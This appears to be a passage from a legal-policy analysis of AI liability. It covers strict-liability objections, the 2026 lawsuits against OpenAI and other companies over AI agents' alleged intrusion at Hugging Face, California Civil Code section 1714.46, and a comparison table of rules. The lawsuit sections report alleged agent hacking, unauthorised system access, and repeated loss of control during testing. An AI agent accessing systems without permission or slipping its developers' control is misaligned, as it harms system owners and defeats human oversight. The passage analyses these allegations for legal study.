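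Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, raises three objections to strict liability: it might not work, it could curtail open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The second objection is serious for derivative versions of open models. A developer that has published its weights can't inspect or recall every copy, so it would carry a risk it can no longer control. Some developers would stop publishing weights. That may be part of the purpose for models that could contribute to a catastrophe, but it would also remove models that people use for research and ordinary business. As for the third objection, a developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes has a reason to do the customers' work itself.

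Strict liability could also fail to deter because a developer can't pay more than it owns. The threat of a $100 billion judgment has less effect on a company worth $5 billion than on a richer one. Compulsory insurance could help. In the invoice example, the firm could have fixed its model for $5,000 but would owe nothing under the strict-liability bill. Its incentive has to come from ordinary liability for carelessness, so it matters that the draft preserves that liability.

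### Lawsuits over the 2026 intrusions

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 led to several lawsuits in California. These cases involve no human attacker intervening between the developer and the harm, so they are only a partial guide to misuse.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI on September 29. It argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint relies on a California computer-crime law that forbids knowingly accessing a system, or causing someone to access it, without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". LASST wants a court order to prevent further hacking (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court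 to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

LASST also invokes section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI can't argue as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The law firm Baker Botts concludes that the section does not create strict liability and that plaintiffs must still prove the AI caused the harm and the harm was foreseeable.

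That reading follows closely from the text. But while the section stops OpenAI from blaming its agents, it doesn't establish that OpenAI *knowingly* caused the access. To show that, LASST will need evidence of what people at the company knew, such as the warnings staff received before the intrusion.

The section is one of the few laws that explicitly mention those who modify AI, but it would have little effect on the invoice firm, because the firm's natural defense is that the attacker caused the theft, and the section still allows that defense. It would matter more if the firm had turned the assistant into an agent that stole passwords without being asked.

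On November 12, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the July intrusion and later incidents at several companies, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library. The plaintiffs are seeking a court order rather than damages, so the court wouldn't have to divide any particular loss among the companies.

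Four days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is the closest of the three to the problem of combined causes. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during testing, and ran models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". The state argues that these decisions together made the attack "entirely foreseeable".

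OpenAI can't easily argue that each decision was harmless alone, because it made both. The invoice firm is in a different position, since it controlled the fine-tune but not the jailbreak or the service's filters. The complaint also states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Any incidents OpenAI knew about before July would be strong evidence of foreseeability, but those it discovered afterward would be much weaker.

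OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The state wants $2,500 for each proven violation (EconoTimes, 2026, *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches*). The total would be $2,500 if the whole attack counted as one violation, or about $1.75 million if each of the roughly 700 agents involved counted separately. For a company of OpenAI's size, a court order changing how it tests models would matter far more than either sum.

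Other officials have used pressure instead of lawsuits. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that demanded information about the intrusion.

No court appears to have ruled on the merits of the three suits by early December 2026, so their factual claims remain allegations and their legal theories are untested. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

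### The invoice firm under each rule

The table compares how each rule treats the firm and the attacker's choice.

| Rule | Position of the invoice firm | Effect of the attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No duties, because it isn't a frontier developer | A cyberattack counts only if it lacks meaningful human oversight |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | No duties, because it isn't a large developer | Harm doesn't count against a developer unless three conditions hold |
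| RAISE Act, as signed | No duties, because it isn't a frontier developer | Same as California |
| Federal FRONTIER Act bill | No duties, because it isn't a frontier developer | Same as California, except that help with a cyber weapon can count |
| EU AI Act | Not a model provider, because its training run was too small | Doesn't affect who is a provider |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Possibly liable as a manufacturer, but not for purely financial losses | Doesn't reduce the firm's liability to the victim |
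| Model bill on product liability | Possibly liable alongside the original developer, if the model is a defective frontier model | The firm can argue that its conduct wasn't a proximate cause |
| Model bill on catastrophic harm | Exempt, while the original developer is strictly liable | No defense for the original developer if the harm was reasonably foreseeable |
| California Civil Code, section 1714.46 | Subject to ordinary liability, and can't blame the AI's autonomy | The firm can still argue that the attacker caused the theft |
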